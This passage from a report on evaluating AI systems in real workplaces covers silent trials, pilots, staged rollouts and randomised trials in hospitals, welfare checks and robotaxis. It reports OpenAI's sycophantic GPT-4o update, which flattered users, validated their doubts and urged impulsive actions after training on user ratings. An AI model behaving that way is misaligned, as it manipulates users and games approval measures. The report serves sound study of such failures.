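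Sepsis Watch has not been shown to cause net harm. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation, which developed it, says that the hospital has doubled its rate of completing the recommended three-hour treatment steps since the launch, though this measures process rather than patient outcomes. The hospital had another reason to improve, because the government was preparing to publish hospitals' results. The registered study of the launch put all 32,003 patients in a single group, according to Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch*, so it had no comparison group without Sepsis Watch. The extra calls and chart reviews added work that may well have been worthwhile.

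### Radiologists who set the advice aside

Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina observed radiologists at a large American hospital for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). Three departments used AI tools, for breast cancer, lung cancer and the assessment of children's bone age. In all three, the tools' results often conflicted with the radiologists' first impressions and came without an explanation, which left the radiologists less certain than before. In the laboratory experiments on mammography, by contrast, radiologists often went along with wrong suggestions.

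Only one of the three departments consistently considered the tools' results in its final decisions. Its radiologists had developed ways of questioning a result and relating it to what they knew. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this, and the AI's output did not inform their final judgments. A hospital in that position pays for the tool and spends extra time reviewing its results, with little benefit.

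This does not contradict the experiments, because Dratsch and colleagues had set out to build trust in the tool and their volunteers had no long experience of it. But it means a hospital cannot tell from a laboratory result whether its staff will trust a tool too much or ignore it, and two departments in the same building can differ.

### A scribe pilot in England

AI scribes had done well in several trials before health services in two English counties tried one built into their patient records. In one Pennsylvania trial, time spent on notes fell from 10.3 to 8.2 minutes. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the English pilot, which ran from May to September 2025. The researchers interviewed 45 people, including managers, vendors, doctors and secretaries, and observed 16 hours of consultations.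 They spoke to users before the pilot and again about a month into it.

Clinicians liked being able to look at the patient instead of the screen, and many thought this improved the conversation. But they spent a lot of time between appointments cutting trivial details from the scribe's summaries and adding what it had missed, such as drug doses. Secretaries did some of this editing too. Respondents reported no material time savings overall, and nobody in the study supported a full rollout of the built-in system at that stage.

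Some of the extra work came later, for whoever read the note. English general practitioners (GPs) tend to write very short notes. One said that it took five minutes to read the scribe's account of a previous appointment, compared with 20 seconds for his own notes. Combined with the Pennsylvania result, his figures imply that the scribe saves 2.1 minutes when a note is written but adds 4.7 minutes each time someone reads it. The saving would disappear if doctors reread more than 45% of notes. One GP's estimate is a weak basis for a forecast, but studies that time only the writing of notes would not measure the extra reading time.

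The scribe also changed how doctors talked. It could record only what somebody said, so they began to describe their observations and reasoning aloud. Some thought this was good practice. One GP talked as if there were "a ghost in the room" and felt "a bit more robotic". The researchers noticed the same thing when they watched, which makes it more credible than if it had come from interviews alone.

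The built-in scribe's notes contained errors and omissions, so it is not a clean example of a system that met its specification. Other problems would have remained even with a perfect transcript. For example, medical secretaries had to fill in perhaps 50 different referral forms. Doctors also could not adjust the scribe's instructions without approval, because the vendor had to check that each template worked everywhere.

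The pilot also lasted only a month, which is hardly enough time to learn to use a built-in system well. Cresswell and colleagues point out that the effort of setting one up might prove worthwhile over a longer period. But the users described themselves as confident with technology and open to AI, so their verdict probably didn't come from prejudice. The extra editing came to light while the health service could still decide against a wider rollout.

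### Nurses and many tools at once

Most evaluations look at one system at a time, but a nurse may work with several. In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, published *AI Comes for Nursing*, by Wells and Park. They drew on focus groups with nurses, a workshop, and industry and news sources to list the AI tools a nurse meets in a typical day. They then examined three in depth: those for scheduling shifts, monitoring patients and writing up charts.

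Their report opens with a fictional nurse, Susan, who deals with at least eight kinds of AI in a twelve-hour shift. A scheduling system has assigned her a shift she asked not to work, and she cannot find anyone with the power to override it. A remote nurse interrupts her visit to one patient to send her to another. She also has to check AI-written summaries for errors. Each tool might pass its own evaluation even if together they leave her less time for patients.

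This idea is plausible and deserves a proper test, which Wells and Park do not provide. Susan is a composite of several nurses' experiences, so her day cannot show how many nurses meet eight kinds of AI in a shift, or whether their patients fare worse. The AI Now Institute describes its health research as "action-oriented" in *Expanding Our AI and Healthcare Portfolio*, and Wells and Park openly oppose the "haphazard" introduction of AI. Nurses who are unhappy with these tools may also be more willing to join a focus group about them. Although their accounts are good evidence that such problems occur, they are a poor guide to how common the problems are.

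A hospital could partly answer the question by following a random sample of nurses through whole shifts and recording each interruption, the tool that caused it and what the nurse was doing at the time. It could do the same on wards with fewer tools.

### Early visits and late ones

The fieldwork differs most in when researchers arrived.

| Fieldwork | Stage of use | Main problem observed | Grade |
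|---|---|---|---|
| Elish at Duke | Before launch | Alarm fatigue and doctors' distrust | Foreseen |
| Beede and colleagues in Thailand | Before and during a study in 11 clinics | Needless referrals and delays | Caught early |
| Sendak and colleagues, and Sandhu, at Duke | During and after a pilot in one emergency department | Unplanned work for nurses, disruptive calls | Caught early |
| Cresswell and colleagues in England | Before and during a pilot | Time spent editing and reading notes | Caught early |
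| Lebovitz and colleagues in the United States | After three departments had adopted AI tools | Uncertainty, and advice that went unused | Found late |
| Wells and Park in the United States | After hospitals had adopted many tools | Combined burden on nurses | Found late, if confirmed |

The researchers used similar methods throughout, so the grades mostly reflect how early they got access. Google and Duke invited researchers to watch their own systems in use, and English health managers opened their pilot to evaluators. Developers who expect trouble, or don't want to hear about it, are less likely to give that access. The table may therefore overstate how well fieldwork would catch problems early with a typical vendor.

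Elish's row also depends on a generous reading of "foreseen". Clinicians at Duke had already been through one failed alert, so they had an obvious reason to worry about the next. But they named the danger for this system before it affected anyone, and the team designed the nurses' role around it, though nobody predicted how much work that role would take.

### Small samples, cost and interpretation

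Critics of fieldwork object that it covers too few people and places. Eleven clinics and fifteen interviews do sound thin next to 25,326 images. How many sites are enough depends on what the researchers want to know. If a problem occurs in a share *p* of clinics, and researchers visit *n* clinics chosen at random, the chance that they come across it at least once is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Researchers who visit 11 clinics have a 91% chance of seeing a problem that affects one clinic in five, but only a 43% chance of seeing one that affects one in twenty. If they visit a single hospital, their chance of seeing the more common problem is 20%. A few visits are enough to discover the ordinary difficulties of a workplace, but finding rare ones requires other methods, such as a way for staff to report problems after launch.

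In practice, researchers seldom choose sites or people at random. At Duke, department leaders invited staff to the interviews, and four of the fifteen participants had helped develop Sepsis Watch. The formula also doesn't show how often a problem happens within a clinic. Researchers need counts for that, such as the Thai system's rejection rate.

The objection that fieldwork takes too long is weaker. Elish spent about 35 hours observing and interviewing people before the launch of a system that took Duke two and a half years to build. The English researchers observed for 16 hours. Analysis takes far longer than the visits, and repeated visits can spread over many months, but fieldwork need not cause delay if developers run it at the same time as an accuracy study, as Google did.

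Interpretation is the more serious difficulty. The researcher decides what to write down and what it means, and in several of these studies she worked for the organisation that had built the system. Staff may also complain about a new tool simply because it is new. At Duke, nurses thought the model was accurate and doctors doubted it. More interviews would not have shown who was right. The nurses had received data from the project team about its successes, while several of the doctors were still asking for such feedback.

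Researchers can guard against this by checking what people tell them against other evidence. In Thailand, nurses complained about rejected pictures, and records confirmed that a great many had been rejected. Talking to people with opposing interests also helps, because a problem that both nurses and doctors describe is unlikely to be just one group's grievance. Researchers would normally be under pressure to play down problems with their employer's products, so Google's account of trouble with its own system is more believable than the same account from a competitor.

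Fieldwork is best at finding workflow disruption, which people feel as it happens and are usually glad to describe. The Thai nurses knew that patients were waiting, because the patients complained. But even careful observers can miss harm that the people they are observing cannot see. A Chicago dispatcher could not tell that a gunshot alert had made a caller wait an extra minute, and a doctor who is slowly losing a skill may not notice.

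## Silent trials, pilots and staged rollouts

Google's researchers could correct a harmful referral rule in Thailand while only 11 clinics were using their system. An organisation can plan for such corrections by limiting how many people a new system affects at first. It can run the system without showing users the output, use it openly in a small area, or expand it in steps.

| Design | Who is affected | Harm it can reveal | Harm it tends to miss |
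|---|---|---|---|
| Silent trial | Nobody | Faulty or missing data, too many alerts | Anything that depends on how people react to the output |
| Pilot | People in one area, or over a few months | Extra work, early misuse, unfair errors in live cases | Small effects, slow loss of skill, the reactions of other institutions |
| Staged rollout | More people at each step | Overload and rare events, as numbers grow | Harm that nobody measures, or that takes longer than a step lasts |

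### A kidney model that flagged every scan

Some infants have hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by urine not draining properly. It clears up without treatment in some children, while others need surgery. Doctors repeat ultrasounds every few months for years and sometimes order painful tests. A team at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children built a model to predict from a single ultrasound whether a child would need surgery. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model did well on stored scans, with an AUC of 0.90.

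From August to December 2020, the team ran the model on the clinic's new scans without showing its predictions to the doctors treating the children. The AUC fell to 0.50, no better than chance. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged all 523 scans.

The team suspected that the new patients were too young, or that too many had problems with the right kidney, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main cause was the file format, because the stored scans were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new scans as JPEGs raised the AUC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model on both sets and ran a second silent trial on 711 further scans, in which the AUC was 0.91. The second trial is the fairer test, because the team had used the first set of scans to find the fault.

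In Zave and Jackson's terms, D included a false assumption about the file format. If doctors had been using the model, they would have seen every child classified as needing surgery.

The second trial also shows how many false alarms to expect. The model flagged about 73 of the 75 scans from kidneys that later needed surgery, and about 293 of the other 636, so four in five flags were false. The model could still be useful, because it cleared nearly half of all scans and the team had set the threshold to miss as few cases as possible.

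Hiding the predictions from surgeons made the results easier to trust, because the team counted a kidney as obstructed if surgeons eventually operated on it. Surgeons who had seen the predictions might have operated because of them, and the model would then have looked more accurate than it was.

### What a hidden system cannot reveal

Silent trials are becoming more common in medicine. *STEP* (2026), which presents software for running them on pathology slides, cites a review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues that identified 75 silent trials in 16 countries. Some of the trials used measures with no clinical value, and no formal guidelines exist, according to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026). Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to be mandatory before hospitals adopt AI tools.

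Even a good silent trial cannot show how people react to the system. In one British evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, radiologists could not see the software's output. The researchers point out that this eliminated the risk of automation bias, but it also meant they could not measure it. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that silent use also cannot directly establish whether a tool reduces pathologists' workload.

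A silent trial can show how many alarms a system raises, but the number may change once staff respond to them. Nurses who act on an infection alarm will treat some patients earlier, which may prevent later alarms. Managers may also raise the threshold if staff complain. The count is still good enough to rule out a system that raises more alarms than staff could handle.

### Amsterdam's welfare pilot

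Caseworkers in Amsterdam check each welfare application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and make unannounced home visits. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first check. The city had reason to be careful, because the Dutch government was about to collapse over a scandal in which officials, using an algorithm, had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud.

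Under its specification, Smart Check had to send fewer people to investigators, find problems in a larger share of them, outperform caseworkers and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age.

Bias can mean several things. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the first version of the model:

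| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of applicants with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks unfair to non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and to Dutch applicants on the last. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, making a model fairer on one measure can make it less fair on another. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly.

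The city then ran, in effect, a silent trial. The model scored applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city also checked its caseworkers' record and found the opposite pattern, as they had made more errors against Dutch nationals and women.

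The city corrected the model by changing how much weight each past case carried in training. Western and non-Western applicants then had almost the same share of wrongful flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. By these measures, Smart Check had met its fairness and accuracy requirements.

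In mid-2023 the city tried the model on nearly 1,600 live applications. It sent more people to investigators than before and was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that warranted investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

The excess of investigations probably arose because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the city had set the threshold for a flag too low, a mistake it could easily have fixed. Nobody has explained why the bias reversed.

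Some of the gap between women and men may have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A 22% higher rate for women would mean it wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. If the model treated both groups equally, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. Reliably detecting a true gap of this size would take about 6,400 applications, or a year or more at the pilot's pace. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months of testing, which seems reasonable on these figures. But real applicants would have faced wrongful investigations in the meantime.

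The city may also have had no separate caseworker process to compare with the model during the pilot, which would have left it unable to tell whether caseworkers would have treated women any better. The Pulitzer Center article describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old process. The Algorithm Register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged, which fits the Lighthouse account better.

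Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because he would have found it hard to defend a model with such bias. The project had cost the city roughly €500,000. In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee that represents people on benefits, had asked the city to end the experiment, partly because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members had also feared discrimination, but only the pilot showed which groups the model would treat worse.

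Smart Check's harm was caught early, but the system failed its own requirements on live cases, so it is not a clear example of one that met its specification and still did harm. After stopping it, the city went back to caseworkers whose errors fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, so unfair investigations continued.

### A chatbot update that users liked

Nobody can run a full silent trial of a chatbot, because what a user types next depends on the chatbot's last answer. OpenAI instead tests updates to ChatGPT on stored questions, asks experts to chat with the new version, and runs A/B tests, in which a small number of users get the new version and the rest keep the old one.

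In April 2025 OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's main model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), tests on stored questions generally looked good and users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update, but some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off". OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and launched the update.

The new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. By Sunday the problem was clear, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

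OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the company's tests before launch tracked it, so the update passed them despite breaking the specification.

The A/B tests used the wrong measure because they relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI had added a reward based on those ratings during training, so it was checking the model against something it had trained the model to get. Testing with more users would have made OpenAI more confident in the result without correcting this bias.

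Small tests also often miss rare harms. Suppose one user in 100,000 would act on dangerous advice. A test with 20,000 users would have an 82% chance of including no such user. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so the full rollout would reach about 5,000 such users.

OpenAI monitored the update closely for two days, but only after releasing it to everyone. If it had paused at 1% of users, about 5 million people would have been using the sycophantic version instead of up to 500 million. It might not have noticed the problem at that stage, since users in the A/B tests had not reported it. OpenAI found the problem late but reversed the update within days. The company warned of risks to mental health but did not report how many people were harmed.

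OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future launches and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release, even if the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users try certain updates early so they could give direct feedback.

### Taxis that stop when unsure

When a driverless car cannot find a safe way to continue, it usually stops. This may be safest for the car and its passengers, but it can delay an ambulance behind them. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which stopped cars blocked traffic, including one in Austin that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a shooting.

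In 2023 the companies Cruise and Waymo were running hundreds of driverless taxis in San Francisco. Cruise's cars determined automatically when to pause and wait for advice from remote staff, who did not continuously supervise the driving, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

By 8 August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had written 55 reports of driverless cars interfering with its work, Mission Local (2023) reported. The vast majority dated from May onwards, when the cars' operators were increasing their activity. The count later rose to 74. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) notes that no incident definitively led to an injury, but that the cars delayed emergency crews and took up their attention.

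State regulators tracked collisions but not blocked streets or obstructed fire engines, according to Firehouse's *San Francisco Chief Irked with Robotaxis Tangling with Firefighters*. The fire chief told the California Public Utilities Commission about the problem before it voted on expanding the service, but the commission still approved the expansion. Its permit for Cruise put no limit on area, hours or number of cars, and the city's transport and planning agencies complained about this when they asked for the decision to be suspended (SFMTA, SFCTA and San Francisco Planning, 2023).

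A week after the vote, a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, injuring a passenger. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then asked Cruise to scale back its operations, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Dozens of reports about blocked crews had not prompted such a response. The fire department had caught the harm early, but it had no power to limit the number of cars.

### The December blackout

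On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). They also sent so many requests at once that a backlog left cars standing in the road, waiting for answers.

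*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) gives the most detailed account. Waymo's 829 cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. About 96% of these stops ended when the car drove on, but an ambulance blocked by a disabled Waymo arrived 40 minutes late. One emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars, compared with six on the previous Saturday.

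The blackout caused much of the disruption that day, and the city says it cannot fully separate the blackout's effects from those of the driverless cars. Most of the extra 911 calls were unrelated to the cars. Waymo says its cars have 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury than human drivers in San Francisco. If that is right, they may well make the city safer overall, even though they made this emergency worse.

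Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. Suppose each car in a blackout drives for ten minutes between requests, and the remote staff can answer 40 requests a minute. The staff can then keep up with about 400 cars.

| Cars in the blackout | Requests per minute if no car has to wait | Average wait | Cars standing still |
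|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 300 | 30 | Almost none | Almost none |
| 600 | 60 | 5 minutes | 200 |
| 800 | 80 | 10 minutes | 400 |

With up to 400 cars, the staff can roughly keep up. With more, the wait grows until the cars are stopped for long enough that requests fall to 40 a minute. A pilot with 300 cars would not reveal this problem, even if it included a real blackout.

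Hiring staff in proportion to the number of cars would not solve this if the company based the ratio on ordinary days, when few cars need help at once. In March 2026, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026), Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, which could be plenty on most days.

Stopped cars can also trap one another. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out that some of the taxis were blocking others, so a car might have been unable to move even after it got its answer. This problem also depends on density, because it occurs only when taxis stop close together.

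Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and blocked roads. They were writing about driverless cars in general, so by a strict standard they did not foresee the failure of Waymo's protocol. The failure was found only when the company already had hundreds of cars in the city.

Waymo has since updated its cars to cross dark junctions more decisively and changed how it responds to outages. These changes fixed the queue for remote help but did not prepare the company for every kind of crowding. On 4 July 2026, several of its cars ran out of battery in heavy holiday traffic and had to be towed, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed* (2026).

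### Making a rollout catch harm

A staged rollout can reveal a harm only if it is dense enough to produce it. Chicago's early tests of ShotSpotter covered a few square miles and created too few alerts to slow the police noticeably. A city can learn more from the same number of devices or cars by concentrating them in one district, where the alerts will need the same officers or the cars will block the same streets. Concentrating cars would not overload a remote help centre that serves the whole country, so a taxi company would also need drills in which many cars need help at once. San Francisco has asked regulators to make companies take part in emergency exercises, both on paper and on the road.

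The people running the rollout also have to measure the right thing, and those the system could harm, such as firefighters in San Francisco, are best placed to choose what that is. But they should not have to collect all the data themselves. City staff recorded only some of the problems on the day of the blackout because they were busy with the emergency. Waymo's cars record their stops automatically, but the company treats the details as confidential, so the city cannot see how long each stop lasted or whether it was near a fire station.

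A rise in problems is hard to interpret without a comparison group. Amsterdam could have randomly assigned half of its applications to caseworkers and the rest to the model, then had the same investigators check both without knowing which group each application came from. Chicago switched on ShotSpotter in different districts at different times, which created a useful comparison, but nobody used it to guide the rollout.

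Somebody who sees the results must be able to stop the expansion. Groot Wassink had that power in Amsterdam. OpenAI's expert testers could only report their doubts, and San Francisco's officials still depend on the state to do so. After the traffic breakdown on 4 July 2026, Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, submitted a letter of inquiry, KQED reported. It helps to agree in advance on what result would stop the rollout, because by the time the results arrive, the people in charge have usually spent years on the project and can find reasons to keep going. The limit could be a certain number of blocked ambulances per thousand cars.

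## Randomised trials in real workplaces

Amsterdam's pilot did not show whether caseworkers would have treated the same applicants any better than the model did. A *randomised trial* answers such questions by assigning people at random to work with or without a system. In the studies of gunshot detection and AI scribes, the districts or doctors with the technology may have differed from the rest. Random assignment does not depend on how violent a district is or how busy a doctor is, so in a large trial the groups start out much alike, even in ways that nobody has measured. Any later difference between them comes from the system or from chance, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance would produce.

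### Assigning patients, clinicians or clinics

A trial of clinical software can randomise patients, clinicians or whole clinics. Randomising patients gives the largest sample, but clinicians who treat both groups can carry habits, good or bad, from one to the other. If the software reminds a clinician to check one patient's blood pressure, she may remember to check the next patient's too, even if that patient is in the comparison group. That group then gets some of the benefit, and the software looks less useful than it is.

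Assigning clinicians avoids this as long as they don't pass on what they learn to colleagues. Assigning whole clinics prevents even that, but it makes the result less precise. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. If each clinician sees *m* patients, and ρ measures how alike their results are on a scale from 0 to 1, the trial needs

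1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

times as many patients as one that assigns patients individually. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, planned a Kenyan trial with 100 clinicians, 90 patients each and a multiplier of 1.5, which implies a ρ of about 0.006. Their 9,000 patients would be worth 6,000 individually assigned ones. If they had assigned the 16 clinics instead, with the same ρ, the 9,000 would be worth only about 2,200.

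### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs the 16 clinics, which provide primary care in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma instead of a medical degree. In early 2025 Penda gave half of its clinical officers a tool called AI Consult. Each time a clinical officer finishes part of a patient's record, OpenAI's GPT-4o reviews it. A green mark means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers optional advice. A red alert is a pop-up that the clinical officer must acknowledge before continuing. Penda wanted the tool to catch errors but interrupt staff only for serious risks.

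The tool was reasonably good at identifying visits with treatment errors. Independent doctors found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red alert about treatment, and in 34% of those that ended with a green mark.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had in effect chosen at random which clinicians got the tool within each of 15 clinics. A panel of 108 doctors, who did not know which visits involved AI, rated the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff were authors.

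In the first month with the software, clinicians often left red alerts unresolved, and treatment errors fell by only 4%, which could have been chance. Penda then coached clinicians individually, appointed enthusiastic colleagues to promote the tool, and showed each clinician how they ranked against their peers. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%. In the comparison group, it would have been about 40%. The 13% reduction therefore reflects both the tool and the campaign to get clinicians to use it.

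Clinicians also learned from the alerts. Over the study, the share of visits that began with a red alert fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who could see the alerts, and hardly changed among the others. If Penda had randomised patients instead of clinicians, clinicians would have applied some of what they learned to patients in the comparison group.

Penda phoned patients eight days after their visit. About 60% did not respond, and among those who did, the difference between the groups could easily have been chance. The study's figures imply roughly these numbers:

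| Per 1,000 visits | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a treatment error, judged from the notes | 565 | 495 |
| Visits with a diagnostic error, judged from the notes | 345 | 290 |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days | 43 | 38 |

The reviewers found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, yet fewer than one in twenty of the patients who responded still felt unwell. Most of the errors either did no noticeable harm within eight days or were mistakes in the records rather than in the care itself. Preventing 70 of them per 1,000 visits might therefore help very few patients.

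### Treatment failure in the Kenyan trial

Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial from April to July 2025, with 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers, and reported it in 2026. The main outcome was patients' recovery. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned the patients, and family doctors judged each reported event without knowing which group the patient was in.

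The notes improved again. In 2,000 reviewed visits, the odds of a better reviewer rating for the diagnosis or the treatment plan were about 70% higher with the tool. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

The unadjusted percentages make the tool look slightly worse, but after Agweyu and colleagues adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher). The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the tool group and 401 in the comparison group, while another had 90 and 585.

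An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose treatment fails for 3% of patients at clinic A and 1% at clinic B, and the tool cuts both rates by a fifth, to 2.4% and 0.8%. Clinic A treats 800 of the 1,000 patients with the tool but only 400 of the 1,000 without it. The tool group has about 21 failures and the comparison group has 18, even though the tool helped at both clinics.

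In the Kenyan trial, the best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. A substantial increase in ordinary treatment failures is therefore very unlikely. Agweyu and colleagues also consider a large benefit unlikely, but the evidence for that is weaker, because 13 fewer failures would be a reduction of more than half from the base of about 20 per 1,000. They designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it had little chance of confirming a smaller benefit.

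The trial provides much less evidence about rare, severe outcomes. Fourteen patients with the tool and 17 without it went to hospital or died, which is compatible with anything from a 70% reduction in the odds to almost a doubling. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says that detecting modest effects on such outcomes could require more than 100,000 patients.

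Several factors may explain why better notes did not lead to clearly better health. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, pointed out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves. Clinical officers could also copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, and a thorough follow-up plan would earn a better rating whether or not they explained it to the patient. Clinicians also disregarded many serious warnings, partly or wholly. In a review of 1,000 red alerts, doctors considered 92% of the advice safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed it fully in only about 20% of cases.

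Some benefits, such as strokes prevented by treating high blood pressure, may take longer than 14 days to appear, but clinicians with the tool did not diagnose high blood pressure more often. Another possibility is that some comparison clinicians had used AI Consult before and kept the good habits they learned from it. The trial began in the same network four days after the earlier study ended.

Nothing suggests that patients were worse off with AI Consult, so it is not a case of a working system that did harm. It also caused little disruption. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups, and patients were equally satisfied. The model cost 4 cents per patient, less than the 15 cents saved on antibiotics. The case shows that a process measure, such as the error rate, can improve much more than patient outcomes do. A health service that had seen only the 2025 error rates would probably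 have expected a much larger benefit to patients.

### Two plans for the same patient in Nigeria

Notes leave out whatever a clinician failed to notice, so a later reader cannot catch every mistake. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, avoided this problem at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A community health worker examined each patient, wrote a care plan and revised it after feedback from a language model. A doctor at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards compared the two plans without being told which one the model had influenced.

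Every patient had a plan made with AI and a plan made without it, so the researchers did not need to assign patients or staff to groups. They randomised only which plan the doctor saw first. For ethical reasons, nobody used the model's advice to treat patients, so the trial could measure the quality of the plans but not patients' recovery.

After receiving the model's feedback, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients, and they reported that the model helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. The doctors who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans and in about one percentage point fewer of the revised plans, a difference that could have been chance. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed medicine, but useless tests rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients.

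University doctors then reviewed the notes of 59 of these patients, mostly ones whose original plan looked harmful or changed a lot. They judged that the feedback had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The doctors who had met the same patients found a drop of less than four points, which could again have been due to chance.

The university doctors had more training and may have been right, particularly about the long-term danger of high blood pressure, which accounted for much of the disagreement, but the clinic doctors may have known that a patient would not keep up a more aggressive treatment. Laboratory test results were independent of either group's opinion. The model's feedback led health workers to add 27 tests for anaemia and 15 for urinary infections, with one positive result in each group, and to drop 31 malaria tests, 30 of which would have been negative.

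The health workers did not filter out poor advice very well. The model made about 3.8 suggestions per patient, and 53% of them would have brought the plan closer to the clinic doctor's, compared with 58% of the suggestions that the health workers followed. This is worrying for hospitals that rely on staff to catch a model's mistakes, although these health workers may have been less careful than usual because they knew their plans would not affect anyone's treatment.

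Abaluck and colleagues' results show that people who read notes can see an improvement that people who have met the patient do not. The results do not show that Korom and colleagues' error rates were wrong, because Abaluck and colleagues tested a different tool from AI Consult, with less experienced staff and no long coaching campaign.

### Cardiac arrest calls in Copenhagen

When someone's heart stops, the dispatcher who answers the emergency call has to recognise it quickly and tell the caller how to start chest compressions. Copenhagen's emergency service tested software that listens to calls and warns the dispatcher of a suspected cardiac arrest. On 108,607 recorded calls, the software recognised 84.1% of cardiac arrests, compared with 72.5% for the dispatchers who had taken the calls, according to *Machine learning tool to recognise cardiac arrest in emergency calls*.

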